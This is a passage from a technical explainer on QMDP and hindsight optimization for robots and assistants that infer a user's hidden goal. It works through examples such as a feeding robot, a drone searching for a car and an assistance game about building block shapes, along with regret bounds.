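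Control is less of an issue when the person and the robot work separately. In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (2016), Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues put four boxes on a table between a person and a robot. The person tied a ribbon around each box, and the robot stamped each one with a marker. They could work in any order, but it was hard to tie a bow on a box while the robot was stamping it.

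The hidden goal is now the box that the person is about to use, and the robot has to choose a different one. If the person's goal is box g, the robot's cost-to-go is

V_g(x) = min over boxes r other than g of V_r(x)

where V_r(x) is the cost of reaching box r, and r runs over the boxes that the robot has not yet stamped. The robot averages its action values over the person's possible goals, as before. Suppose the person's hand is moving towards boxes 1 and 2, and box 3 is the nearest to the robot. Box 3 is the best choice whichever of the two the person wants, so the robot can start moving immediately. A predict-then-act robot waits to find out whether the person wants box 1 or box 2, although the answer makes no difference to what it should do.

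The robot inferred the person's goal from the path of their hand, which is safe here because the robot does not move that hand.

Twenty-eight people did the task three times, once each with a robot that used hindsight optimization, one that used predict-then-act and one that followed a fixed sequence. The experimenters counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's, even if they did not touch. The robot spent no time in collision with hindsight optimization, compared with 0.44 per cent of the time with predict-then-act. People also spent less time idle with hindsight optimization.

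The difference in collisions is small in absolute terms. The predict-then-act trials lasted 60.6 seconds on average, and 0.44 per cent of that is about a quarter of a second. Hindsight optimization kept the robot out of the person's way more successfully, but its trials lasted 65.9 seconds, over 5 seconds longer. Whether that is worth the extra time depends on how much a close approach matters. It may matter little with a marker pen, but a quarter of a second could be important with a sharp tool.

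### Assistants in two games and a file browser

Fern and colleagues tested similar ideas outside robotics, with 12 computer science graduate students playing two games. They defined a rule called H, which is exactly QMDP, but their experiments used approximations to it that take less computation.

One approximation, Hd, is QMDP with a fixed model of how users behave, so the computer doesn't have to re-solve the planning problems as it learns about a particular person. Another, Hr, estimates the value of each action by simulating what happens if the assistant takes that one action and the user then finishes the task alone. Hd,r combines the simulation with the fixed user model.

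The simulated versions average over goals as QMDP does, but they don't assume that the assistant will soon know the goal. The assistant does nothing after its first action, so it would have no use for that knowledge. The score is the expected cost of helping once and then stopping, which is a plan the assistant could carry out. If the user model is accurate, this score is never below the optimal cost, whereas a QMDP score is never above it. Good results with Hr or Hd,r support averaging over goals, but they are not evidence for QMDP's assumption that the goal will soon be known.

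| Rule | Who finishes the task after the next action? | User model | Effort saved in the door game | Effort saved in the kitchen game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (QMDP) | User and assistant, with the goal known | Updated | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hd | User and assistant, with the goal known | Fixed | 51% | 54% |
| Hr | User alone | Updated | 55% | Not tested |
| Hd,r | User alone | Fixed | Not tested | 64% |

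The savings are calculated by comparing the number of actions the user took with the number a perfect player would need without help. Real players make mistakes, so the assistants may have saved them more than the table shows.

In the door game, the user crosses a grid of 49 squares to collect wood, food or gold, and must open a door to enter each new square. The assistant can open one door before each of the user's moves. Opening the wrong door is no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant should open whichever door the user is most likely to need. If wood has a probability of 0.4 and lies to the east, while food and gold have 0.3 each and both lie to the north, the north door is the better choice. An assistant that considered only the most likely goal would open the east door.

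Opening doors at random would save 25 per cent of the user's actions. An assistant that knew the goal would save only 78 per cent, because the user always opens the first door. Hr and Hd achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible saving. They saved about half the effort even for people who took roundabout routes, and players said in a survey that they liked being free to take them.

Fern and colleagues tested the folder assistant, which used Hd,r, on 810 recorded requests to open or save files, without live users. They simulated a person who accepted a suggested folder whenever it shortened the route. Reaching the right folder took 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an earlier prediction program and 2.6 for the Windows default. The assistant improved on the earlier program because it revised its suggestions after each click and considered all 226 folders, including ones the user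 had never opened, and neither change depends on QMDP.

The kitchen game shows most clearly how a QMDP-like assistant behaves with people. The user prepares one of eight dishes. The assistant can fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but it cannot pour anything or put an ingredient back, so a wrong guess can leave the user with extra work. Hd usually waited until one recipe was much more likely than the others, while Hd,r acted sooner and saved the user more effort.

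QMDP also waited too long in the spearing example, where it held the fork still after the exact plan would have acted. The kitchen result fits that pattern, but it does not prove that assuming the goal will soon be known caused the delay. The two rules also differ in whether they assume the assistant will keep helping, which changes both the value of a good action and the effort needed to repair a bad one.

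## Why does the method never seek information?

QMDP never takes an action just to learn something, because it plans as if the answer will soon arrive whatever it does. This can also make it wait too long for an answer that may not come. Before changing lanes, for example, a careful driver glances over one shoulder. The glance doesn't move the car, so its only benefit is information. *Offline Belief State Planning*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022), gives it as an example of an information-gathering action, a kind whose value QMDP can estimate poorly. A driver who followed QMDP would expect to know in a moment whether the lane was clear, even without the glance, and so would have no reason to look.

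Javdani and colleagues call the failure to seek information the primary drawback of hindsight optimization, and they credit the point to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, the paper that introduced QMDP.

### What the score leaves out

Written out in full, the QMDP score of an action a is

Σ_g b(g) [ C_g(x,a) + Σ_x′ T(x′ | x,a) V_g(x′) ]

The method scores an action using the current belief about the user's goal, the action's cost, the states it may lead to, and the cost-to-go from each state once the goal is known. The score does not include P(u | x,g), the probability of the user's next input, because those probabilities cancel out when the rule is derived. Two actions with the same cost and physical result therefore get the same score, even if one would reveal more about the goal.

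Suppose the feeding robot can pause for a second with its camera pointed at either the plate or the user's face. The user's gaze nearly always shows which bite they want, while another picture of the plate adds no information. Both pauses take a second and leave the fork where it was, so QMDP gives them the same score.

An exact planner would choose the second pause. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, describe exact planning as treating actions that change the world and actions that bring information in the same way. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* gives equations in which an exact planner picks a separate next action for each possible observation, while QMDP picks one for each possible hidden state. A revealing observation helps the exact planner choose a next action that better suits the goal. In QMDP's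 calculation, the next action already suits the goal perfectly, so no observation can improve it.

One can also put a number on what an observation is worth. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, define the expected value of information as the gain in expected value from seeing an observation before acting. For costs, this becomes

value of information = V(x,b) − Σ_u P(u | x,b) V(x,b_u)

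Arora and colleagues prove that the value of information is never negative, since a robot can always ignore what it observes. But if we replace the true cost V with the hindsight value Σ_g b(g) V_g(x), the value of information is zero for every observation. The hindsight value is linear in the belief, and the average of the possible beliefs after an input equals the belief before it, so the average hindsight value after the input equals the hindsight value before it.

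The true cost is usually lower when the robot is nearly certain of the goal than when it is undecided, so a joystick push that moves the belief either way lowers the average cost. In the spearing example, choosing a bite took 7 seconds on average before the first push and 5.5 seconds after it. The push saved 1.5 seconds, so it was worth waiting one second for it. The hindsight value was 4 seconds at every belief, so a push could not lower it.

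### Learning by accident

A QMDP robot still learns from every input, but it never chooses an action to get a better observation. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe this information gathering as "incidental, rather than intentional".

Arora and colleagues discuss a version of a standard test problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and opening the other door earns 100 points. Listening reveals where the tiger is but loses 1 point. They write that QMDP would never listen, because someone who already knew the tiger's position would have no reason to.

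Their own formula gives a different result. If the agent listens and then knows where the tiger is, it earns −1 + 100 = 99 points, whichever door the tiger is behind. Opening a door at once earns 50 on average. QMDP therefore listens and then opens the right door, which is the best possible behaviour. But it would also assign 99 points to listening if the agent were deaf, so a deaf agent following QMDP would keep listening for ever.

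The argument does apply to a planner that guesses or samples one hidden state and takes the best action for that state. Unlike QMDP, such a planner would never listen, for the same reason it would never wait between the two goals on the grid.

According to a theorem in the same paper, every planner of this family is suboptimal if some action is never optimal when the state is known but provides information worth more than the action's cost. The tiger problem is a counterexample to this claim for QMDP. Such an action is still a useful warning sign, and an engineer can often spot one without solving the POMDP.

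### When the user gives no input

In the grid example, the robot's hand is at (0,4), with one goal two squares to the west and the other two squares to the east. The goals are equally likely, and the user is not touching the joystick. The robot can now also ask which goal the user wants. The question costs 0.6, and the answer is always true.

The table compares each action's QMDP score with its true cost. The true cost is the expected total cost if the robot takes that action and then acts optimally, while the user stays silent unless asked.

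| Action | QMDP score | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 + 2 = 3.1 |
| Ask | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 |
| Move west or east | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0.6 + 2 = 3.6 |

QMDP's score for asking is exactly right, but its scores for waiting and moving are each too low by 0.6, the penalty for asking. A robot that waits or moves first will still have to ask afterwards, whereas QMDP assumes that it will get the answer without asking.

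So the robot waits. Because the user gives no input, the belief stays at 0.5 and the three scores don't change, so the robot keeps waiting forever. After six steps it has spent 3 units and is still at (0,4), whereas asking at the start would have finished the whole task for 2.6 units.

Two errors combine here. The first is that QMDP gives information no value. In its calculation, asking differs from waiting only in costing 0.1 more, so the robot would ask only if the question cost less than 0.5. If the user is silent and the robot doesn't ask, its best option is to try one goal and then, if necessary, the other, which takes 4 units on average. Knowing the goal reduces this to 2, so asking is in fact worthwhile whenever it costs less than 2.

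The second error is that the method underestimates the harm of delay. It rates waiting (2.5) as better than moving (3) only because it assumes the robot will learn the goal one step later. This error remains if we remove the option to ask a question. The robot still waits forever, although it could finish the task by trying the goals in turn.

Setting the penalty for waiting to 0.7 would hide both errors. Asking would then have the lowest score, so the robot would ask and finish with a total penalty of 2.6. But it would ask because asking had become the least penalized way to pass the time.

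The guessing problem from the paper on tighter POMDP bounds shows the second error in a setting where the agent has no question to ask. QMDP scores waiting at 0.9 or more and guessing at 0.5. But waiting always produces the same observation, so the agent's belief stays at 0.5 however long it waits. The agent puts off guessing at every step and never earns anything. It would guess at once only if the discount factor were below 0.5, meaning that a point earned one step later was worth less than half as much as one earned now.

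A real arm is less likely to stall completely, because it moves slowly towards the more likely goal at beliefs where the grid robot would wait.

People also seldom stay silent forever. A short standoff is more likely. If a user who lets the arm do most of the work stops to see what it will do next while the arm is waiting for input, neither moves until the user pushes the joystick.

### A drone looking for a car

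Arora and colleagues also describe a task in which a planner scores much lower if it ignores the value of information. A drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and a car is in one of the eight outer cells. The drone earns 100 points for entering the car's cell and loses 1 point for every other move. It can also give up 2 points to climb, see the whole grid and come back down. The flight ends when the drone returns to the middle or its losses exceed 5 points.

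A drone that knows where the car is earns 99 points if the car is in a side cell and 97 if it is in a corner, for an average of 98. A drone that climbs first therefore earns an average of 96. Arora and colleagues report that a drone using hindsight optimization at every step earns only 34.125.

That number matches a short loop through three outer cells and back to the middle. The drone finds the car in three cases out of eight, earning 99 points in one and 97 in the other two, and loses 4 points in each of the remaining five. The budget Arora and colleagues state seems to allow a longer search, which would narrow the gap but not close it, because the drone cannot visit all eight cells within that budget.

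QMDP's scores for the first step are close. Climbing scores 96, which is correct. Flying north scores about 96.5, because QMDP assumes the drone will learn the car's position after one move and so lose little by setting out in the wrong direction. QMDP therefore chooses north by about half a point, and the result is far worse. If the penalty for climbing were 1 point instead of 2, climbing would score 97 and the drone would climb. A designer cannot judge from QMDP's scores how much worse a wrong choice will be, because the scores for the uninformative actions are badly wrong.

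A shared-autonomy robot such as an assistive arm gets new evidence whenever its user pushes the joystick. Nobody steers the drone, though, so unless it climbs, it learns about a cell only by flying there.

### Why the designers accepted the limitation

Javdani and colleagues base their defence of the method on this difference. They assume that the user gives input continuously, and argue that the robot then gains information automatically when it matters. While every goal requires the same movement, the user's input reveals nothing about the goal, but the robot doesn't need to know it yet. Once the goals require different movements, users with different goals push in different directions, and the robot's belief about the goal shifts.

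Javdani and colleagues also see a benefit in not seeking information. To learn about the goal through motion, a robot arm would have to move its hand to a place where people with different goals would push in the most different directions. The user may not want the hand there and would have to bring it back. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that people get frustrated when a system treats them as an oracle that answers its questions. It also cites work by Koval and colleagues in another area of robotics, where information was easy to get and the approximation performed about as well as methods that plan to gather information.

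The argument is convincing when the user steers continuously and can show what they want, but weaker when the joystick prevents this. While a user in the feeding task is turning the fork, their input may not indicate which bite they want, even if the robot could already be moving towards it. A short question might then save time, but QMDP cannot calculate whether it would.

A detour that moves the hand to an awkward place also takes control away from the user, while a question that takes half a second may not bother them much. The frustration that Javdani and colleagues describe should be included in the penalty for asking. On the grid, a robot that values information would stop asking once that penalty rose above 2. If waiting had a slightly lower penalty than asking, QMDP would never ask, whether the user would welcome the question or find it annoying.

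### A search for situations that go wrong

Some failures of a hindsight-optimization robot have causes other than the method's failure to value information. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched systematically for failures, using a publicly available version of the software for the arm. They chose to test hindsight optimization partly because they had found it robust in many environments, which made its weaknesses hard to find by hand.

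In the simulation, a simulated user guides a robot arm to one of two or three bottles on a table. Each scenario consists of the bottles' positions and five sideways errors in the user's path, each of up to 5 cm. The search is for scenarios in which the arm takes a long time to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which collects bad scenarios of many kinds. Searching for the single worst scenario would not be very informative, because it might find a user who always pushes the wrong way, which is easy to think of and unlikely to happen. MAP-Elites divides a chart into cells, with the distance between the bottles on one axis and the size of the user's errors on the other, and keeps the slowest scenario it has found for each cell. It begins with 100 random scenarios, then repeatedly picks a stored scenario, changes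 it slightly and runs the simulation again. It keeps the new scenario if its cell is empty or if it is slower than the one already there.

After 10,000 simulations with two bottles, MAP-Elites had filled 63 per cent of the chart and random search had filled 48 per cent. On a second chart, which measured how closely the user's inputs followed the best path, MAP-Elites filled 63 per cent and random search filled 22 per cent. Random search did badly there because five random errors are almost never all close to zero, so it rarely tested a nearly perfect user.

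Fontaine and Nikolaidis expected the arm to fail when the user's path was very noisy, and it did, by going to the wrong bottle and staying there. They did not expect it to fail with a user who steered almost perfectly, but it did when one bottle stood close behind the other and the user wanted the back one. The arm stopped at the front bottle although the user was still pushing towards the back one.

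### How the arm gets stuck

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced both failures to the cost function and the user's weak inputs. The cost falls near a target, and the robot also uses the cost to interpret the user's inputs, so it treats time spent near a bottle as evidence that the user wants that bottle.

The example values from the robot arm section show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the hand is at the front bottle, the back bottle is 20 cm further on, and a full push moves the hand at 10 cm per second. The table gives the extra cost, or detour, from pushing towards the back bottle for one second, and the resulting change in the odds that the user wants the front one.

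| User's push towards the back bottle | Detour if the goal is the front bottle | Detour if the goal is the back bottle | Odds of the front bottle after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2.7 times as high |
| 2 cm per second | 0.12 | 0.80 | 2.0 times as high |
| 5 cm per second | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.1 times as high |
| 10 cm per second | 1 | 0 | 0.4 times as high |

Each second of gentle pushing towards the back bottle doubles the estimated odds that the user wants the front one. Under the model, a user who wants a distant object is likely to move at full speed, so a slow push counts as evidence that the target is close. As the probability of the front bottle rises, the robot pulls harder towards it. Once that probability is almost 1, the pull cancels a push of 2 cm per second when the hand is only 2 cm past the front bottle.

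The simulated user often pushed gently, because its speed was proportional to the distance to the next point on its path. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had seen something similar in pilot tests with people, whose inputs rose sharply when they wanted to correct the robot and fell again afterwards. When the simulated user pushed as hard as possible, the arm came free. A real person could therefore always reach the right bottle, but only by pushing hard against the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick.

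Removing the part of the cost function that falls near a target fixed both of the failures that Fontaine and Nikolaidis examined. The robot still used hindsight optimization, so the approximation was not the main cause. However, removing the falling cost also makes it harder for users to adjust the final grasp, which is why it was included. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest making the distance at which the cost begins to fall depend on how far apart the objects are. They also suggest penalizing actions that make the robot very confident of one goal, or allowing some probability that the user has changed their mind.

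### Telling the causes apart

An engineer can often find the source of a failure by looking at the robot's belief. In the example with the silent user, the belief was 0.5 for each goal, which was correct given the evidence. The robot still chose the wrong action, so the approximation was at fault. In the example with the two bottles, the robot became confident of the wrong goal while the user was pushing towards the right one, so the fault was in the user model, which here includes the distance-based cost.

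Valuing information would have done little for the robot with the bottles, because a planner that is confident in its belief expects little benefit from asking. On the grid, if the robot's belief in the west goal is 0.95, going there first has an expected cost of 2.2, compared with 2 if it knew the goal. Based on that belief, the answer would save only 0.2 on average, so even an exact planner would not ask at a cost of 0.6. If the belief is wrong and the user wants the east goal, the answer would have saved 4.

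The robot can also move badly because its cost function is wrong, even when its belief about the goal is right. An arm whose cost function ignores obstacles may try to reach a glass through the vase in front of it, even if the user has named the glass aloud. Running the robot again with the goal given to it tests for this problem. If it still moves badly, neither better prediction nor a well-timed question will help.

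## How far from optimal is it, and when is it exact?

The hindsight value can be close to the true optimal cost even when the robot that relies on it performs very badly. In the grid example, suppose the hand starts at (0,0), goals A and B are equally likely, the user never touches the joystick, and the robot can ask about the goal at a cost of 0.6. A robot that knew the goal would need six moves, so the hindsight value is 6. The optimal cost is 6.6, for one question and the same six moves. The hindsight value is 9 per cent too low, but the QMDP robot goes north four times and then waits at (0,4) forever, so its cost grows without limit.

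QMDP can also act optimally when the hindsight value is well below the true average time. In the spearing example, suppose the user's pushes point to the correct bite 95 per cent of the time. QMDP holds still for one push and then spears the bite it points to, which takes 1 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.3 seconds on average. No other plan is faster, yet the hindsight value is still 4 seconds, about 25 per cent lower.

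The value error, V(x,b) − V_HS(x,b), is a poor guide to the policy's loss, which is the policy's expected cost minus V(x,b), because the robot's choice depends on how the actions' scores compare. If every score is too low by the same amount, the robot still picks the right action. But an error of 0.6 in some of the scores is enough to make it wait instead of asking.

### Checking a policy by simulation

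An engineer can measure a policy's cost without solving the POMDP. The computer draws a goal from the belief, simulates a user with that goal, runs the policy until the task ends, and repeats this many times. Call the average cost J. No policy can beat the optimal one, and the hindsight value is never above the optimal cost, so

V_HS(x,b) ≤ V(x,b) ≤ J

apart from sampling error in J. The policy's loss is therefore at most J − V_HS(x,b). If a simulated robot averages 6.2 on a task with a hindsight value of 6, a better planner could save at most 0.2.

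The lowest QMDP score is also a lower bound, and often a tighter one. In the original spearing example it is 5 seconds, and the QMDP policy takes 7.7, so the policy loses at most 2.7 seconds. Its actual loss is 1.2 seconds. Spearing a bite at random takes 7 seconds, so it loses at most 2. Simulating both policies would show that guessing beats QMDP on this task, which you couldn't tell from the QMDP scores alone.

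In *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Hauskrecht scored controllers in this way on a maze of 20 rooms, averaging 2,000 simulated runs of 60 steps each. If a robot stalls, such a cut-off can make a failure to finish look like a merely poor result. After 60 steps, the silent user's robot has made four moves and waited 56 times, at a cost of 32, but it has not finished. The guarantee also holds only for the simulated user, so it does not cover real people if they push differently.

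Hauskrecht also proves a guarantee that needs no simulation. Suppose an engineer has a lower and an upper bound on the optimal cost, and they differ by at most ε at any belief. A controller that looks one step ahead using either bound then loses at most

ε (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. QMDP is such a controller, because looking one step ahead with the hindsight value gives the QMDP rule. But the guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.95, the loss could be 21 times the gap between the bounds, and with γ = 0.99 it could be 101 times. As γ approaches 1, the limit on the loss disappears, which is consistent with the grid, where there is no discounting and a small gap goes with an unlimited loss.

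### Better estimates of the cost

Hauskrecht puts QMDP in an order with several other approximations. The paper works with rewards, so for costs the inequalities run the other way:

hindsight value ≤ QMDP ≤ fast informed bound ≤ optimal cost ≤ cost without observations

The estimates use different assumptions about what the robot will know at each decision. The table gives these assumptions and the resulting estimates for the spearing example.

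| Estimate | Known when choosing the next action | Known when choosing the action after that | Spearing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight value | The full current state | The full new state | 4 |
| QMDP | The belief | The full new state | 5 |
| Fast informed bound | The belief | The full old state and the new observation | 5 |
| Optimal cost | The belief | The new observation | 6.5 |
| Cost without observations | The belief | Nothing new | 7 |

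In the equations, the only difference is how far inside the sums the minimum stands, and each move inwards can only lower the result.

Hauskrecht's own contribution, the fast informed bound, helps when a robot is unsure of its position. Suppose an unreliable wheel might have taken the robot one room too far. QMDP assumes that the robot will know which room it is in now, while the fast informed bound assumes only that it will know which room it was in before the move, along with its latest sensor reading. The robot may still be unsure whether the wheel slipped, so the estimate is more realistic. In the maze, the fast informed bound gave tighter estimates than QMDP and better control on average, but Hauskrecht warns that no theory guarantees better control in other problems.

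This improvement disappears when the only thing hidden from the robot is the user's goal. The state consists of a position and a goal. Because the goal doesn't change, knowing the old state reveals the current goal, and the robot observes its new position. Together, the goal and position give the full new state, which is exactly what QMDP assumes the robot will know.

The algebra gives the same result. Let F_g(x,a) be the fast informed bound for action a when the goal is g. It satisfies

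F_g(x,a) = C_g(x,a) + Σ_x′ Σ_u min_a′ [ T(x′ | x,a) P(u | x′,g) F_g(x′,a′) ]

The two probabilities don't depend on the later action a′, so they can move outside the minimum. The input probabilities then add up to 1, leaving

F_g(x,a) = C_g(x,a) + Σ_x′ T(x′ | x,a) min_a′ F_g(x′,a′)

This is the ordinary equation for a known goal, so F_g(x,a) = Q_g(x,a), and averaging over the belief gives the QMDP score. The engineer would get the same scores with more computation. By Hauskrecht's estimates, each round of updates can take longer by a factor of the number of actions times the number of observations, or 1,200 with 12 movements and 100 possible joystick readings.

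### Do newer bounds escape the problem?

*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* proposes three bounds that are at least as tight as the fast informed bound. The simplest, called the tighter informed bound, assumes that the agent learns the full state after a delay of two steps instead of one. Computing it requires storing action values for every belief the agent can have one step after knowing the state exactly.

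In a hidden-goal problem, an agent that knew the state one step ago still knows it, because the goal is fixed. All those beliefs are therefore certain of the goal, and the stored numbers are again the known-goal action values. The longer delay helps once, at the robot's real belief, because the robot must now choose two actions before it learns the goal. In the spearing example, this raises the score for holding still from 5 to 6 seconds. The delay doesn't make the estimate more realistic at every later step, as it would in a general POMDP, because no new uncertainty about the goal arises.

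The paper's experiments include a similar case called RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover knows its own position but not which rocks are worth collecting. All the uncertainty is present at the start. The smaller version has 201 states, and the software had to store only 202 beliefs, one for each known state plus the initial belief. The fast informed bound and all three new bounds on the reward were 18.3, although the best achievable reward is about 16.9. On a version with about 12,500 states, the new bounds lowered the estimate from 28.5 to 27.2, but the best policy that the solver found earned only 20.9.

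The initial belief in that list matters because the paper's tightest bound, the optimized tighter informed bound, treats each future belief as a mixture of stored beliefs and picks the most informative mixture. In the spearing example, the belief after one left push, 0.73 in A, is a mixture of 55 per cent the initial belief and 45 per cent certainty about A. The software can therefore take into account that the robot will still be partly uncertain about the goal. This raises the bound to 6.5 seconds, exactly the optimal cost.

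This works because the fork stays where it is while the robot waits. On the grid, the stored initial belief is for a hand at (0,0). Once the hand has moved north, that belief has the wrong position and can't be part of the mixture, which leaves only beliefs that are certain of the goal. With the silent user, the optimized bound stays at 6, the same as the hindsight value. An assistive arm moves nearly all the time, so it would rarely benefit.

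### When the gap is zero

For some problems the hindsight value is exactly right. This happens when one policy, using only the user's inputs and the observed positions, costs as little for every possible goal as a robot that knew the goal from the start. In symbols, V(x,b) = V_HS(x,b) exactly when there is a policy π with

V_g^π(x) = V_g(x) for every goal g with b(g) > 0

To prove this, take any policy π that doesn't know the goal and subtract the hindsight value from its expected cost:

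Σ_g b(g) V_g^π(x) − V_HS(x,b) = Σ_g b(g) [ V_g^π(x) − V_g(x) ]

No term on the right can be negative, because knowing the goal never makes the best cost higher. If the optimal policy's cost equals the hindsight value, the terms sum to zero, so each is zero and the optimal policy matches the known-goal cost for every possible goal. Conversely, if some policy makes every term zero, its cost equals the hindsight value. The optimal cost is at least the hindsight value and at most that policy's cost, so it equals both.

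The condition depends on which goals are possible, not on how probable they are. If the gap is zero when two goals are equally likely, it is also zero when one of them has probability 0.99.

The gap between a policy's cost and the hindsight value is also the expected sum of the policy's detours, where a detour is the extra cost of an action compared with the best one for the user's goal. With the silent user, the only detour is the question, which raises the cost from 6 to 6.6. In the spearing example, the exact plan's one-second wait and its wrong guesses, which add another 1.5 on average, raise the cost from 4 to 6.5.

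A zero gap therefore means that the robot never makes a detour. It can follow the shared part of the routes to the possible goals, but by the point where the routes separate, the user's inputs must have ruled out every goal that requires a different move. On the grid, the hindsight value is exact if the user names the goal at any time during the four moves north. It is not exact if the user gives only noisy pushes, because any number of them leaves some chance of the other goal.

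Even when the gap is zero, the QMDP robot may not achieve the optimal cost. Suppose two equally short paths lead around a vase in the hand's way. The robot's camera can see the user's eyes, which reveal the goal, only from the left path, and the user gives no other input. The best plan is to go left, which costs 6, the same as the hindsight value. But QMDP scores both paths 6, since neither is a detour for any goal. If it breaks the tie by going right, the robot reaches the fork without knowing the goal and stalls.

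An engineer could tell the robot to prefer the more informative action when scores are tied, but if the left path cost just 0.01 more, QMDP would go right every time.

### Does the user supply the information anyway?

Javdani and colleagues defend hindsight optimization by arguing that users keep giving inputs, so the robot learns the goal without having to look for it. We can use the condition for a zero gap to tell when this argument is right.

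The gap is zero in the most favourable case, where the user and the robot choose from the same set of movements, only the robot's command moves the hand, and the user always pushes in a direction that is best for their goal. In the model used by Javdani and colleagues, the robot sees the user's input before it acts, so it could copy every push and never make a detour, whatever the goal. QMDP also reaches the optimal cost. It gives no weight to goals that the push has ruled out, and following the push makes no detour for any goal that remains. If QMDP picks a different movement that also makes no detour, copying the user is still a perfect policy from the new position, so ties do not raise the cost.

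The defence is therefore strongest when the user steers perfectly, but such a user needs the least help. Two things can go wrong with real users.

The defence of QMDP requires inputs that identify the goal quickly, as well as arriving without any effort. In the original spearing example they identify it too slowly, and QMDP takes 1.2 seconds longer than the exact plan. When pushes are right 95 per cent of the time, QMDP makes the best choice.

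Javdani and colleagues cite in support a 2014 study by Koval and colleagues, which comes from a domain where information is easy to gather. The study therefore supports the claim that QMDP works well under that condition, but it can't show that the condition holds for a person with a joystick.

The other problem arises when the user has to give the same input for every goal, but the robot's best action already depends on the goal. For example, the user may still be turning the fork when the robot could be moving it towards a bite.

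The defence fits wrapping gifts beside a robot better than it fits steering an arm. The person's hand moves independently of the robot's, so in the model the robot receives the same evidence whatever it does, and QMDP loses nothing by ignoring how informative each action is. QMDP can still make the robot wait too long for the person to choose a box. Real people may also react to the robot, for instance by avoiding a box it is reaching for, and its movements would then affect both what it learns and what the person does.

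### Help that a user can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, prove a limit on how much a simple rule can lose when the user can ignore the assistant's help without penalty. Before each user action, the assistant offers to make one action easier, for example by opening a door. If that action is good for the user's goal, the user takes it and the assistant earns one point. Otherwise, the user does something else and the assistant earns nothing. An assistant that knew the goal would earn a point every time, so the regret is the number of offers the user rejects.

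The rule keeps a list of the goals that are still consistent with the user's actions. It offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by the probabilities the goals had at the start. Fern and Tadepalli prove that the expected regret is at most the entropy of those starting probabilities:

expected number of rejected offers ≤ Σ_g b(g) log₂(1/b(g))

If wood has a probability of 0.4 and food and gold have 0.3 each, the limit is about 1.6 rejected doors, however far the user has to walk.

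The proof shows that every rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the assistant offers action a, which suits the goals with the largest total probability, but the user takes another action. If the goals that a suits have at least half of the remaining probability, the rejection rules them all out, so at most half is left. If they have less than half, the goals that the user's action suits also have less than half. Only those goals can remain, so less than half is left.

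After n rejections, the remaining goals therefore have a combined starting probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal is always among them, so there can be at most three rejections if its starting probability was 1/8. Averaging this limit over the goals, weighted by their starting probabilities, gives the entropy of the starting distribution in bits.

Even if the assistant doesn't know the right starting probabilities, it can treat all n goals as equally likely and make at most log₂ n mistakes in any run, which is three for eight goals. In some problems, no assistant can do much better. Fern and Tadepalli describe a tree of choices in which each step is equally likely to lead left or right, so any assistant is wrong half the time. With eight goals, that is 1.5 mistakes on average, half the upper limit.

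The rule uses the starting probabilities, whereas QMDP would use the current belief. The two agree if the user has only one acceptable action for each goal in each situation and the results of actions don't depend on the goal, because each observation then either rules out a goal or leaves its relative weight unchanged. Fern and colleagues prove that the simple rule achieves the best possible expected reward in such cases. The free-information defence is fully correct here because the user acts in the same way whatever the assistant offers. An offer can't affect what the assistant learns, so the assistant might as well make the one most likely to succeed.

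The user can ignore a door but not an arm. If the hand moves towards the wrong cup, someone has to move it back, and a single mistake can lose much more than one point. The proof also assumes that the user never takes an action that is bad for their goal. If one accidental push could rule out the right bite, the assistant might never offer it again, and if no push ever ruled anything out, rejections would not shrink the list. Fern and Tadepalli note that they have no similar guarantee for hidden-goal MDPs in general.

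### When the user tries to be understood

So far, we have assumed that the user acts as though the robot were not there. People who know a helper is watching may choose their actions partly to show what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a class of problems in which this lets the robot know the goal after one step, as QMDP assumes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a model called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share the same reward but only the person knows the goal. In each round, the person acts first, and the robot sees that action before it acts. They extend QMDP to this setting by dividing the game into the present step, in which the robot is unsure of the goal, and a later phase, in which both players know the goal and act as a single agent.

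In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. There are two possible shapes, wide and tall. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

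Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a starting probability of b, and the person wants it and puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people ignore the robot and choose at random among the actions that are equally good for their goal. Someone who wants the wide shape always places the block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in the wide shape is

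b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the most the robot can learn from one action, even if it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33. The tall shape still has the higher probability, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes that shape.

The person can't avoid this by putting a block on top instead, because the robot would then be certain that they wanted the tall shape and would add the block at the side. They get the wrong shape either way. The ceiling reaches one half when b is 1/3, so a person who wants the wide shape can't correct a literal robot that starts with b below 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

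More generally, suppose k actions are equally good for the person's goal, m are equally good for the other goal, and the action taken is among both sets. The new belief is

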